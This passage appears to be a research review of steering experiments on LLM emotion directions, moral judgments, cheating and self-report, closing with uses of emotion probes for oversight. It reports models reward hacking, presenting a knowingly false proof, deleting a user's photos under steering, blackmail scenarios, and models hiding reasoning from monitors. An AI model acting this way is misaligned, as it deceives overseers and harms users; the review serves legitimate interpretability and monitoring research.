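In seven of the ten tests, adding authorization produced significantly more cheating than subtracting it, with differences of 14 to 52 points. Authorization had a more consistent effect than calm and confidence, which had the same kind of two-way effect in only one task. A simple explanation, which doesn't require emotion, is that a model is less likely to avoid a shortcut it represents as permitted.

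But the experiment doesn't fully separate authorization from emotion. Steering toward authorization moved the activations of the model's responses 7.2 units along the authorization direction, but also 3.4 along calm and 2.8 along confidence. Calm had been removed from the vector, but the model evidently still shifted toward calm as it wrote. The researcher also built a version from 50 pairs of stories matched for emotional tone, and its effect was only 3 points, with an interval from −10 to +17. The researcher thinks the matching removed too much of the authorization signal, but the other versions may have worked partly through tone. The matched set was also half the size, so we can't tell from this result which explanation is right.

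The measurements are also noisy. Two language models judged the same unsteered responses to the first task, and one labeled 80% of them as cheating while the other labeled 33%. The table gives unsteered rates of 88% and 76% for what should be the same condition. Such noise probably doesn't explain a difference of 45 points, but it may explain one of 10.

The researcher also trained probes to predict cheating from the activations of the model's responses, then subtracted the probe directions while the model wrote. For the main probe, the average change in cheating was zero according to one judge and −9 points according to the other, mostly because of a single condition. The researcher concludes that adding directions works and suppressing them doesn't, but this doesn't fully explain the results, because subtracting the authorization direction reduced cheating by up to 45 points. The results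 probably differ more because the authorization direction came from stories about permission, while the others came from a classifier, which can use any cue that accompanies cheating. The researcher never removed the emotion directions themselves, so the null result doesn't show whether emotion normally contributes to cheating.

### Moral concepts on a questionnaire

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* steers models directly with five moral concepts from moral foundations theory: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each foundation, the researchers took the average activation for about 200 one-sentence descriptions of violations and subtracted the average for breaches of ordinary social norms. They then used these differences to steer 14 models at seven doses between −0.2 and 0.2, and measured how strongly the models agreed with questionnaire items about the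 same foundation.

In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, agreement rose almost linearly with the dose. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B had a slope of 1.42, so the strongest dose moved its answers by roughly 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by at most 2.25 points in the 11 models the researchers checked, so the steering probably did little damage to the models' general abilities.

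The straight lines are less impressive than they seem. If S(ρ) is the questionnaire score at dose ρ, then for small doses

$$S(\rho) \approx S(0) + S'(0)\,\rho,$$

whatever the vector represents, because any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough range. The researchers also tried every layer and kept the one with the steepest rise among those that passed their test for linearity. A random vector would raise the score at about half of the layers and lower it at the rest, so it might well pass at some layer too. The steering results include no random vectors, so we can't tell how unusual these slopes are.

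A second test is more informative. The researchers steered the models from authority toward care and gave them a different questionnaire, about general values. They subtracted each model's average rating, so a vector that raised every rating equally would have no effect. They expected six scores to move in particular directions, such as concern for others up and conformity down. Across all the models, 76% of these scores moved as predicted. However, the scores overlap, since some are averages of others. If we count each model once, ten models' scores mostly moved as predicted, three models' scores mostly moved the other way, and one model's scores were evenly split. A split at least as uneven as ten to three would occur by chance about 9% of the time.

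These moral vectors may just be emotion vectors, though there is some evidence against this. The researchers scored their sentences with VADER, a program that counts pleasant and unpleasant words, and found no consistent difference in scores between moral violations and breaches of social norms. But word counts can miss how unpleasant a situation is. For example, one sentence describes a teenager laughing at a person who is fumbling with their groceries, which is an unpleasant scene even though "laughing" is normally a pleasant word.

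### Exploitation without deception

Berg and Lulla (2026) steered Llama 3.3 70B with features for antisocial traits in *Exploitation Without Deception*. They had the model answer 140 personality items both as a ruthless manipulator and as a kind person, then looked for the sparse autoencoder features that differed most between the two sets of answers. The top three were labeled "manipulation and control", "disregard for societal expectations" and "acting without consequences". They amplified all three, gave the model 12 short situations, and scored its choices from 1 to 5, with higher scores for darker choices.

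The average score rose from 1.38 to 2.15. Willingness to report a colleague's error for personal advantage and willingness to take credit for a team's work both rose from 2 to 4. The two items about deception, including one about hiding a car's defect from a buyer, stayed at 1, the lowest score.

Berg and Lulla report an effect size of d = 10.62, which would be enormous in a study of people. It divides the change by the spread of the results:

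$$d = \frac{2.15 - 1.38}{\sqrt{(0.05^2 + 0.09^2)/2}} \approx 10.6.$$

But the spread here is between five runs of the same model on the same 12 questions, and it is tiny because the model gives nearly the same answers each time. The large d shows that the result is repeatable. The size of the change is better described as about three quarters of a point on a five-point scale.

Steering also left the model's choices unchanged in a game where it advises another player who can't see the payoffs. That game is poor evidence about deception, because it seems the model's advice didn't depend on the payoffs at all. The model recommended the same option when Berg and Lulla swapped the payoffs between the two options, and a prompt telling it to be deeply Machiavellian didn't change its choices either.

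The two deception items are better evidence because their scores can change. Under the Machiavellian prompt, the 12 items averaged 4.83, or 58 points out of 60. The other ten items can total at most 50, so the two deception items must have scored at least 8 out of 10 together, compared with 2 out of 10 under steering. The features therefore made exploitation more attractive without making the model more willing to deceive on these items. Two items are a small sample, but the pain vector produced a similar pattern, with many more deletions and almost no false answers. Berg and Lulla suggest that safety training protects honesty especially well, which would explain why such different vectors have little effect on it.

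The results on the moral dilemmas in the same study are harder to interpret. Without steering, the model endorsed harm in 20% of dilemmas where the harm achieved little. Amplifying the features raised this to 48%, but suppressing them also raised it, to 40%. Three other features, which Berg and Lulla had chosen by searching for labels such as "narcissistic", raised it to 46%. These three features left the scores on the 12 situations at baseline, so steering with just any features doesn't explain the change in those situations. It might explain the change in the dilemmas, but the study didn't test random features, which could settle this.

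### Comparisons within one experiment

All three studies found that directions other than emotions can change moral answers or conduct. They can't show whether emotion has a weaker or stronger effect than these directions, because the models, tasks and doses differ from those in the emotion experiments. Even in the cheating study, the researcher tested emotion and authorization in separate runs with different doses.

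*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* still provides the most direct comparison in moral dilemmas. It found that vectors for emotional, consequentialist and relational context had similar effects. But outside morality, Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, found that pleasantness has a special effect. In their experiment, a model describes alternating visits to two meaningless places, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". The researchers fix the text in advance, then add a pleasant or unpleasant vector while the model processes the visits to one zone. They switch the steering off before asking the model where to continue, so it can influence the choice only through the cache, which stores the model's results from earlier tokens.

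Five of seven models preferred the zone more as the vector became more pleasant. Berg and Kaiser compared the vector with 24 random directions and with directions for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small, and fast versus slow. The unemotional directions had smaller effects at the same dose. When the researchers asked which zone the model would rather avoid, the effect reversed, so the vector wasn't just making one name more likely.

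The effect need not involve the model's own mood. Steering during text that described visits by a person called Maya changed the model's choice about as much as steering during the model's own visits (0.99 to 1.08 times). It also changed the model's predictions about Sam, who had never visited either zone. The vector seems to have marked a zone as good or bad for anyone. An emotion vector in a moral dilemma could similarly mark an option as bad, which is close to making a moral judgment.

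### From steering to mediation

Even a clear special effect of emotion vectors wouldn't show that emotion normally drives moral choices. In this diagram, an arrow means "influences":

```
                    injected vector
                           |
                           v
threatening text --> fear pattern --> harmful choice
        |                                   ^
        |                                   |
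        +--------- other patterns ----------+
```

In steering, the experimenter injects a fear pattern at a chosen strength instead of relying on the text to produce it. This tests whether a pattern of that strength can affect the choice. It doesn't test whether threatening text produces a pattern that strong, or how much of the text's influence on the choice passes through the pattern.

Ablating the fear direction while the model reads a threat would test the upper route without injecting a vector. So would activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another. Copying the whole activation from a calm run would also replace other information about the threat at that point, so a test of fear should copy only the score along the fear direction. Both tests also need controls that make equal-sized changes along other directions.

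No published experiment appears to have done this with an emotion direction and a moral choice. The closest experiments test other parts of the diagram or measure other outcomes.

### What removal and patching have found

*Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) examines where the emotion pattern comes from. Switching off two to four neurons in each layer sharply reduced a model's score along an emotion direction, and switching off more had little further effect. The experiment did not measure whether this changed any later choice.

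Other studies have removed emotion directions and measured how well a model then recognises positive and negative text. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) reports that removing a pleasantness direction built from emotions lowered three models' accuracy by 5 to 37 points, while removing random directions lowered it by at most 0.88 points. The effect is large, but the comparison is uneven. A random direction of the same length usually accounts for only a tiny part of an activation, so removing it changes the activation much less.

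Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, corrected for this in two small Qwen 2.5 models. They built directions for eight emotions, which together span a seven-dimensional space. They then removed just enough of that space to change the activations as much as removing a random seven-dimensional space did. On tweets, the emotion removal lowered accuracy by 2.39 points more than the random removal in the smaller model and by 1.10 points more in the larger one. On film reviews, the differences were 0.66 and 0.57 points, and neither was significant after correction for multiple tests.

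If the emotion space contains more of the activation than a random space, matching the size of the two removals means removing only part of the emotion, so the small differences don't show what complete removal would do. They do suggest that much of the damage in the unmatched comparison could come from the size of the change. Moral choices might depend on these directions even less than recognising whether a tweet is positive does, since that task is closely related to emotion.

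Incomplete removal of an emotion representation can also produce a null result. Tagliabue and colleagues found that removing the pain direction hardly changed the models' replies. Editing the weights brought the pain score to zero, but some interventions made while the model was running reduced it by only about 40%. *Centered Ablation* (2026), which tests four emotions among other concepts, finds that removing a direction at the last layer can leave the concept in place or make the text collapse. A null result is therefore informative only if the researchers confirm that the emotion score fell and that the model still works.

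*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) is a good model for such a test, though it isn't about emotion. The study used half of its prompts to find a direction for a behavior called derailing, then removed the direction while the model answered the other half. Derailing fell from 21 of 50 responses to 9. When the halves were swapped, it fell from 23 to 5. Removing a random direction left the counts at 19 and 23. If removing a fear direction similarly reduced blackmail while the model stayed coherent, that would be much better evidence than any steering result so far.

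*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) steered Gemma 3 27B with an artificial vector and estimated, using statistical mediation analysis, that changes in the model's confidence accounted for 67.1% of the effect on how often it declined to answer. This estimate describes how the vector worked but doesn't show how much the model's ordinary behavior depends on confidence.

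Patching results for emotion are also limited. Keeman measured the model's prediction of an emotion's name, not a moral choice, and counted a patch as successful if that prediction shifted toward the emotion of the text that supplied the activations. In three models, patches from a text about one emotion into a scene about another always succeeded. One of the other comparisons used only eight pairs of texts.

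Patching can also mislead in moral experiments. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) re-examines patching between pairs of moral prompts that differ by a small edit. One early component had an average effect of 0.316 on these pairs, so it could look like part of a moral mechanism. But its effect was 0.300 on pairs about social norms and 0.202 on neutral pairs, and it turned out to carry the identity of the edited word. A patching test of fear would therefore need control pairs with equally large edits that don't change how frightening the text is.

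### Telling the explanations apart

The simplest rival explanation is that steering disrupts the model in general. Random vectors are the usual control for this, and in the games of Lin and colleagues they moved choices as much as emotion vectors did. Checks of coherence and accuracy also help, but a model can still write well and choose oddly. Another useful test is whether adding and subtracting an emotion have opposite effects, as they should unless the unsteered rate is already near a limit. Adding and subtracting both reduced cheating in the cached-file task, and both increased the endorsement of harm in Berg and Lulla's dilemmas. In the cheating study, suppressing and amplifying a single feature associated with cheating both raised cheating by about 25 points.

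Random vectors may be too weak a control, because meaningful directions can affect later layers more than random ones do. A stricter control is a meaningful direction unrelated to emotion, such as indoor versus outdoor. If such directions change moral choices as much as the fear direction does, the effect doesn't depend on emotion.

A shift toward the first option is easier to detect, because experimenters can report the rates for the two option orders separately, as in the button task. They can also reverse the question, as Berg and Kaiser did, to detect a vector that pushes the model toward one option whatever the question.

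Role-play is harder to rule out. Tagliabue and colleagues say their vector may make the model play a character in pain. The emotion pattern would still cause the choice in a sense, but through what the model has learned about how such a character behaves. One test is to find cases where popular beliefs about an emotion differ from its real effects. Disgust may be one, since it barely changes people's moral judgments in experiments but made Qwen3-4B's clearly harsher. That fits role-play, though it could also reflect a tendency to agree with the questionnaire's statements. A more direct test would add the emotion while holding the activations that represent the model's usual assistant character at their normal level. If the effect disappeared, it would probably depend on the model taking on another character.

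An emotion direction may also overlap with a moral concept. A vector built from angry comments will probably contain some condemnation, and a guilt vector almost has to contain the idea of wrongdoing. As with the desperate and decision directions in the blackmail experiment, an experimenter could split a fear direction into parts parallel and perpendicular to a harm direction, then steer with each separately.

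Even that may not be enough, because the authorization vector still made the model calmer after the researcher had removed calm from the vector. The experimenter should also hold the harm score at its unsteered level while adding only the part of the fear vector at a right angle to the harm direction. If the choice still changes, the harm direction isn't causing the change. If the choice no longer changes, fear may work by making the model see more harm in the situation. The emotion could still matter in that case, since fear might influence people's moral judgments in the same way.

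## Whether a steered model can report its state

An experimenter can look for fear or pain in a model's activations, but most people who use a model can only ask it. If its answers were reliable, asking would be an easy way to find out whether an emotion-like state is influencing its choices. Ferrara tested this with the pain vector of Tagliabue and colleagues, which makes Qwen models delete a user's photos, and found that the models almost never reported the state.

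### How the test works

Each trial starts with one of 120 neutral tasks. Ferrara adds a vector at every token while the model reads the task and writes its answer, then asks in a new turn what changed. The model picks one of five descriptions: pain, sadness, fear, an unemotional push, or nothing. Ferrara words the question in three ways, telling the model that researchers may have altered its activations, telling it that they may have injected a pattern into its network, or just asking how it feels. The doses range from 0.3 to 1.5, and 0.6 is roughly the dose used in the original button experiments.

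A model could answer "pain" for reasons unrelated to its internal state, so the test needs controls. Sham runs, which add no vector, show how often the model reports a change anyway. Random vectors show whether it reacts to disruption in general. Ferrara rescaled the random vectors until their effect on the model's next-word probabilities was within 3% of the pain vector's. The rescaled vectors were 0.94 to 1.31 times as long as the pain vector, so in these models a random vector of equal length, the usual control, is at worst slightly less disruptive than the pain vector.

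Steering changes the model's answer to the task, and the model could infer its state by rereading that answer. In the most important control, Ferrara therefore has the model process each finished transcript twice, once with the vector added again over the task and the answer, and once without it. The words are the same both times, so only a difference between the two reports can be attributed to the internal state.

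A steered model's self-reports need to be compared with reports it makes from its text alone. After working under the strongest fear vector, Llama 3.1 8B reported an unemotional push in 15 of 120 trials, but it gave the same report in 20 of 120 trials when it had only its text to go on. The 15 reports are therefore not evidence that the model was even vaguely aware of the steering.

### What the models reported

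Ferrara first tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, and the version of Qwen that Tagliabue and colleagues had fine-tuned to stop denying feelings. With three wordings, four doses and three emotions, this makes 108 conditions of 120 trials each. In 106 of them, there was no trial in which the model named the right emotion with the vector but failed to name it from the text alone. The largest true rate p that would still produce such a result 5% of the time satisfies

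$$(1-p)^{120} = 0.05,$$

which gives p ≈ 2.5%. The other two conditions had one such trial each.

The closest thing to a positive result came from Llama under the strongest steering toward pain. When the prompt mentioned an injected pattern, Llama indicated some change in 8 trials where it had not done so from the text alone, and the reverse never happened. But it didn't identify the change as pain, and one such result among 108 conditions could be chance.

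Qwen 2.5 32B never named pain in 2,880 trials with the pain vector, half of them with fine-tuning and half without. Without fine-tuning, it answered that nothing had changed in all 17,640 reports, including those after sham runs and other vectors. Because the answer never varied, the questions are useless for this model, but this does not show that the model has no access to its state.

Fine-tuning away the 7B model's denials didn't help, because the model switched to another fixed answer. When asked about an injected pattern, it reported one "with no emotional character" in at least 90% of trials in every condition, including sham runs.

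The five answer options may have been a poor fit, since the pain vector mostly makes models write about guilt and worthlessness and none of the options mentions either. But a model that detected any change could still have picked an option other than "nothing". The models without fine-tuning rarely did, and the fine-tuned 7B model's answers about an unemotional pattern were just as common in sham runs. Ferrara also had the smaller models describe their state in their own words. Another model, given only these descriptions, found no more mentions of pain with the vector than without it.

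*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) had already reported a similar result for other changes to a model's activations. Eight open models did about as well as guessing at telling real changes from sham runs (AUROC 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance). One of them, Qwen 2.5 7B, always gave the same yes-or-no answer but tended to state lower confidence after a real change (AUROC 0.647). The pain study found a comparable effect in the probabilities of the answer options. Under the strongest calm vector, Qwen's probability for "calm" rose more than that of any other option in 55% of tasks, compared with 9% by chance. The pain and sadness vectors never produced such an effect.

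### Asking while the vector is on

In these runs, the model is not being steered when it answers. Ferrara therefore repeated the test with the vector active during both the question and the report. He also had the steered model judge the tone of a neutral passage presented as another person's writing, and had an unsteered model judge the tone of the steered model's text. The table shows how often the model named pain in each test.

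| Model | Own state, dose 0.6 | Own state, dose 1.5 | Neutral passage, dose 1.5 | Unsteered reader, dose 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.0% | 37.8% | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Qwen 7B | 0.0% | 1.1% | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen 7B, fine-tuned | 1.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 79.2% |
| Qwen 32B | 0.0% | 2.2% | 6.7% | 20.0% |
| Qwen 32B, fine-tuned | 0.0% | 3.9% | 5.0% | 15.0% |

At about the original dose, the models reported pain in at most 1.9% of trials. At the higher dose, Llama reported pain in 37.8% of trials, but it found pain in a neutral passage just as often, so the vector was probably affecting every answer about emotion. The models also often stopped answering properly at this dose and wrote about how worthless they were, whichever question they had received. The comparison at the higher dose is therefore fairly insensitive, and the lower dose is the better test.

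The last column shows that an outside reader often recognised pain in a model's text when the model didn't report any. The reader also often recognised sadness in the Qwen models' text. So the models didn't use the emotion visible in their own text as evidence about themselves.

Steered models were better at reporting sadness and fear than pain. In 6 of 20 comparisons, the steered model named the emotion more often for itself than for the passage. Under the strongest fear vector, Qwen 7B named fear in 37.2% of reports about itself and 7.5% of judgements of the passage. In two comparisons, the model named the emotion more often for the passage than for itself.

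The comparison with somebody else's passage would also help check whether an emotion vector works. Lin et al. and Banayeeanzade et al. asked steered models to pick their current emotion from a list. Without the comparison, the models' answers may show only that the vector makes one emotion word more likely.

### What a probe and a trained model can read

The vector's effects were still present just before the model answered, so fading can't explain the missing reports. At the last token before the report, a probe told pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy, compared with 58% to 77% from the text-only transcripts. In Llama, the information reached this token in the first layer after the injection through attention, which lets a token draw on earlier ones. It was still there at the last layer, where the model picks its next word.

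This accuracy is less surprising than it sounds because Ferrara added the same large vector each time, so the probe only had to learn to recognize that vector's effects.

To test whether the models could use this information, Ferrara trained them to report it. The training used 80 of the tasks and added a small set of adjustable weights, called an adapter, to the attention layers. All the transcripts contained the model's unsteered answer, so nothing in the text indicated which vector was active. On the 40 remaining tasks, the trained models named the condition correctly in nearly every trial, while the same models without this training never named an emotion. The trained models can evidently put the information into words, but the training may have created that ability rather than drawn on an existing one.

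Training models to name steered directions also generalized poorly to new ones. Ferrara trained another set of adapters on pain, fear, joy, the ocean, bread and one random direction, then tested them on five new directions. Llama named none of the new ones, and Qwen named them in 0% to 6% of trials. Qwen called sadness "pain" every time and anger "fear" in 70% of trials, in each case giving the label of the most similar direction it had learned. Qwen did somewhat better when asked how it felt, a wording not used in training, and named anger in 51% of trials. Since the training never rewarded the new labels, it may have taught the models to avoid them.

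Broader training gives much better results. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models on vectors for 500 concepts and tested them on 121 others. Qwen 2.5 32B detected 95.5% of injections of the new concepts, up from 7.9% before training, and named the concept in 71.2%, with no false alarms. Detection still depended on how similar the vectors were to the kind used in training. When Rivera and Africa built vectors for the same concepts by other methods, Gemma 2 9B detected at least 64% of those with a cosine similarity of about 0.7 or more to the original kind, but at most 9% of those below 0.3.

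Learning to detect steering didn't help the models resist it. All five models that Rivera and Africa tested on factual questions became easier to steer toward a wrong answer after the training. For Gemma 2 9B, the rate of successful steering rose from 14% to 40%. This is partly because the untrained models more often produced nonsense under strong steering, which doesn't count as the targeted wrong answer.

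### Reports after a harmful choice

Ferrara also asked for a report right after the model had pressed a button, using the early version of the task, in which the button was said to relieve pain. After harmful choices made under the pain vector, Qwen 7B named pain in 15.2% of reports when the vector was removed and it had only the transcript, and in 5.8% when the vector was added back. Reports of any change fell from 26.9% to 8.8%. Without fine-tuning, the 32B model made 373 harmful choices under the pain vector, and it never reported pain or any other change afterwards with the vector present.

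This has more ordinary explanations than concealment. The button's description mentions pain, so a model can pick up the word from the transcript. Without a vector, "pain" is a guess based on the text, and the vector apparently makes that guess less likely. The effect also isn't specific to pain. Across all of Qwen 7B's trials, the pain vector reduced reports of a change by 6.6 points, the sadness vector by 5.8, and a random vector by 2.6.

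The vector still changed the models' behavior without producing a matching report. Similarly, Kocielnik and colleagues found that different directions controlled risk-taking and answers about risk-taking. A model's actions in response to its state might therefore reveal more than its reports. Berg and Kaiser told OLMo 2 32B that they had applied an "adjustment" to its internals, without saying what it did, and let the model remove it. The model removed unpleasant steering more often as the steering got stronger, and more often than it removed steering along random directions. However, it had already written text under the adjustment, so it may have been reacting to that text rather than to the steering itself. The same model had also shown no such preference with the reset tool of Tagliabue and colleagues.

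### Models that notice injected concepts

Other researchers have found models that do report injections. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models that he might inject a "thought" into their activations, then injected vectors for words such as "bread" or "justice". A trial counted as a success only if the model said it had noticed something before mentioning the word, and then named the word correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength, and it never claimed to notice an injection in 100 trials without one.

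Noticing an injected vector and naming its concept seem to be different abilities. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B with 821 concepts. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen noticed 54% of injections but named only 14% correctly. Three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". When the researchers switched the vector off before the model answered, the model noticed injections about as often, but at later layers it mentioned the right concept much less. So some of the correct names in these experiments probably come from the vector pushing the word into the answer.

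In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how Gemma 3 27B notices an injection into its activations. A group of features in later layers promotes the answer "no" by default. Features in earlier layers respond to unusual activations and suppress the first group, which allows the model to answer "yes". Before any chat training, the model claimed to notice an injection in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the ability to tell the difference appeared only with training on pairs of better and worse answers. Weakening a model's trained tendency to refuse made it report injections more often.

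### Why the results differ

A strong tendency to answer "no" could explain why Qwen 2.5 32B never reported a change. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) studied the coding version of this model. They steered it only during an earlier turn, as Ferrara did in his main runs, and then measured the probability of "yes" directly. Steering raised it from 0.2% to 0.3%, a change that would be too small to notice in ordinary answers. When they first gave the model a document explaining how a language model could access its earlier states, the probability was 39.9% with steering and 0.8% without. With or without the document, the signal was much stronger a few layers before the output than at the output.

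None of Ferrara's questions came with such a document, so better prompting might reveal an ability that these tests missed. But the same document lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 75% to 38%, so a prompt that helps one model can hurt another. Ferrara also examined the internals of the two smaller models and found little. In one of them, a Llama model, the injected vector raised the last-layer scores for "joy" and "ocean", but not for "pain".

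How well a model detects an injection also depends on how the question is asked. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B's apparent success on yes-or-no questions came entirely from a general shift toward "yes". Yet the same model could tell which of ten sentences had received an injection, with up to 88% accuracy. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result with ten token positions, but it depended on the labels. When the positions were labelled with the digits 0 to 9 in order, Llama found the right one in 72% of trials. When the digits were shuffled, accuracy fell to 36%, and Llama named a position in 87% of trials without any injection. The study also kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best. Picking which of ten places received an injection is easier than Ferrara's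 task, in which the vector covers the whole text and the model has to say what it is.

The layer where the injection is made may also matter. Hahami and colleagues found that Llama's abilities appeared only with injections in early layers, while Ferrara's main runs inject halfway through the model. When he moved the injection to layer 8 and offered only two options, choices did shift toward sadness, joy and the ocean, though not toward pain. A training experiment also suggests that early layers matter. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) taught models hidden preferences through example choices and then asked them to describe those preferences. Qwen3 14B described them much more accurately when the training could change only the first 10 to 20 of its 40 layers, perhaps because later layers could then put the information into words. Large models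 fit this pattern less well, since Claude Opus 4.1 did best with injections two thirds of the way through.

The effects of model size and the kind of state are harder to separate. The clearest unprompted successes come from very large models and from concepts like bread, whose vectors also tend to make the model write the word itself. Ferrara's largest model has 32 billion parameters, and his pain vector hardly ever makes a model write the word "pain". Testing that vector on Qwen3-235B, with the text-only control, would show which difference matters more.

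A model that can detect an injected vector might still be unable to report an ordinary emotion. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials in which the prompt, rather than a vector, pushed the model toward a concept. Four open models often reported these as injections, even when the instructions explained the difference. The models seem to detect that something is unusual rather than that their activations have been changed. Fear that builds up during a threatening conversation fits the text, so it may not register as unusual. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) also shows that having a model rate its state shifts that state, so asking may distort the measurement.

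## What the findings mean for manipulation and oversight

People can use emotion to influence a model's choices by giving it emotional text to read or by steering its activations directly. Anyone who can send the model a message can supply emotional text, and so can anyone whose emails or web pages it reads. Steering requires access to the activations. People who download open weights have that access, as do companies that host a model and anyone who steals its weights, but customers who use a closed model through a chat window don't.

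### Who could misuse steering

The pain experiments show how quickly others can reuse this kind of work. Tagliabue and colleagues used open-weight models and published their code and datasets. Less than two months after the first version of their paper appeared, Lake reported in *Fortune* that someone had used the code to build an "AI torture chamber". This didn't require the model developers' permission, and developers can't recall weights already downloaded. The same access would let someone steer a model toward harmful choices.

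Steering probably adds little, though, for someone who wants harmful output. Anyone with the model's weights can also fine-tune it, and prompts often have a stronger effect than steering vectors. In Berg and Lulla's experiment, a Machiavellian prompt worsened the model's moral choices far more than amplifying antisocial features did.

Steering is more worrying when the person who controls the model isn't the person who relies on it. A company could host an open model and add a steering vector without changing the visible prompt. Asking the model about it probably wouldn't reveal the change, since steered models' answers rarely describe their state. A dishonest host could also use a hidden prompt or extra training, so users would need a way to check a hosted model's behavior that works for any of these methods.

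Far more people can write emotional text than can alter a model's internal representations, but the text's effects on moral judgment seem small in the stronger models. Emotion words barely changed the average ratings that GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash gave. They are also hard to use for manipulation because they can backfire. Mentioning relief, for example, often made models judge an act more harshly.

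### Emotion probes as an alarm

Companies that deploy AI agents often use another language model to monitor the agents' actions, written reasoning, or both. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release, has been tracking how well this monitoring is likely to keep working. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make agents easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to.

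A probe reads the activations, so it could detect desperation that the model never puts into words. This is the main reason to consider emotion probes now, though AISI says that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

Even an accurate probe runs into trouble when misconduct is rare. Suppose that 1 episode in 1,000 is bad, and that a probe catches 90% of the bad episodes and raises a false alarm in 5% of the others. These numbers are invented, and the detection rate is generous for an emotion probe. In a million episodes, the results would be:

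| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Bad episodes | 900 | 100 |
| Harmless episodes | 49,950 | 949,050 |

The share of alarms that are true is

$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.90 \times 0.001}{0.90 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.999} \approx 0.018,$$

or about 2%. The alarm is still informative, because it raises the chance that an episode is bad from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 57. But a company that blocked every flagged episode would stop about 55 harmless ones for each bad one. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%.

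A second monitor could reduce false alarms. If it had the same error rates and checked only the episodes the first one flagged, about 24% of the remaining alarms would be true, and the two monitors together would still catch 81% of the bad episodes. This assumes that their errors are independent. If the second monitor reads the model's text and the probe mostly responds to emotional text, they will often be wrong about the same episodes.

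The 5% figure is also misleading if false alarms cluster in certain kinds of conversation, as they probably would. Tagliabue and colleagues found that the fear direction scored 0.38 standard deviations above average when the user was suffering, but only 0.16 when the user was hostile to the model or put pressure on it. On a crisis helpline, a fear probe would mostly detect callers' distress.

A pain probe could instead raise false alarms. Its highest readings came when users gaslighted the model (+0.85) or repeatedly rejected its work (+0.72), but the model never deleted the user's photos after such conversations, so every alarm in that test would have been false. Threats to shut the model down, which more closely resemble the blackmail scenario, raised the pain score by only 0.23 but the fear score by 0.70. The designer of an alarm would therefore need to know in advance which emotion accompanies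 which kind of misconduct, and the steering experiments don't show this.

### Emotion readings in a deployed developer's tests

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) reports that internal directions for "desperate" and "frustrated" became more active when the model repeatedly failed at a task. In some cases, they were elevated before reward hacking, which means getting credit for a task by exploiting a flaw in how it is scored.

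In one example, the model had to prove an algebraic inequality that can't be proved. The desperation score rose as its attempts failed, dropped when it settled for a trivial version of the problem with the free variables set to zero, and rose again when it briefly expressed doubt that this would work. Near the end, the scores for "hopeful" and "satisfied" rose as the model confidently presented a final proof, which was wrong.

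In another, the model had to answer a simple question with a command-line tool that returned no output. It tried 847 times, using increasingly unusual workarounds. Frustration peaked during the early failures, desperation built gradually, and the "sorry" direction rose at the end as the model drafted an apology for being unable to answer.

An alarm triggered by desperation would have distinguished these two endings poorly. It would have gone off during a long struggle that ended in an honest apology, and it might well have been silent while the model presented a false proof. It could still have been useful earlier in the proof, when the model was about to abandon the original problem. But two examples can't establish how often desperation comes before cheating, and an estimate would also have to count the times desperation rose and the model didn't cheat.

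In both of these examples, a monitor that read only the output could have noticed emotional language. The model wrote "ugh" and "I'm stuck" during the proof, and in the other task it called one of its own workarounds a "desperate hack". Emotion probes would be most valuable in episodes where the probe's score rises while the text stays calm, so researchers should test them on such episodes.

Anthropic describes one use in which false alarms matter much less. It sometimes used signs of negative affect to find and fix badly framed tasks in training. A false alarm there only means that someone checks a task unnecessarily, and a real problem, such as an impossible task or a broken tool, is worth fixing even if the emotion pattern has no influence on the model's conduct.

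Emotion scores also look promising for investigating incidents. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* treats such investigations as a separate part of oversight from auditing a model before deployment and monitoring it in use. An investigator already knows that something went wrong, so the low base rate is no longer a problem. The scores could help the investigator find the part of a long transcript where the model's approach changed and examine it closely.

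A probe for cheating is a more direct way to catch cheating as it happens than an emotion probe. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking and that probes can detect it in real time. An emotion probe might have an advantage before the cheating starts, or with kinds of misconduct for which nobody has collected training examples.

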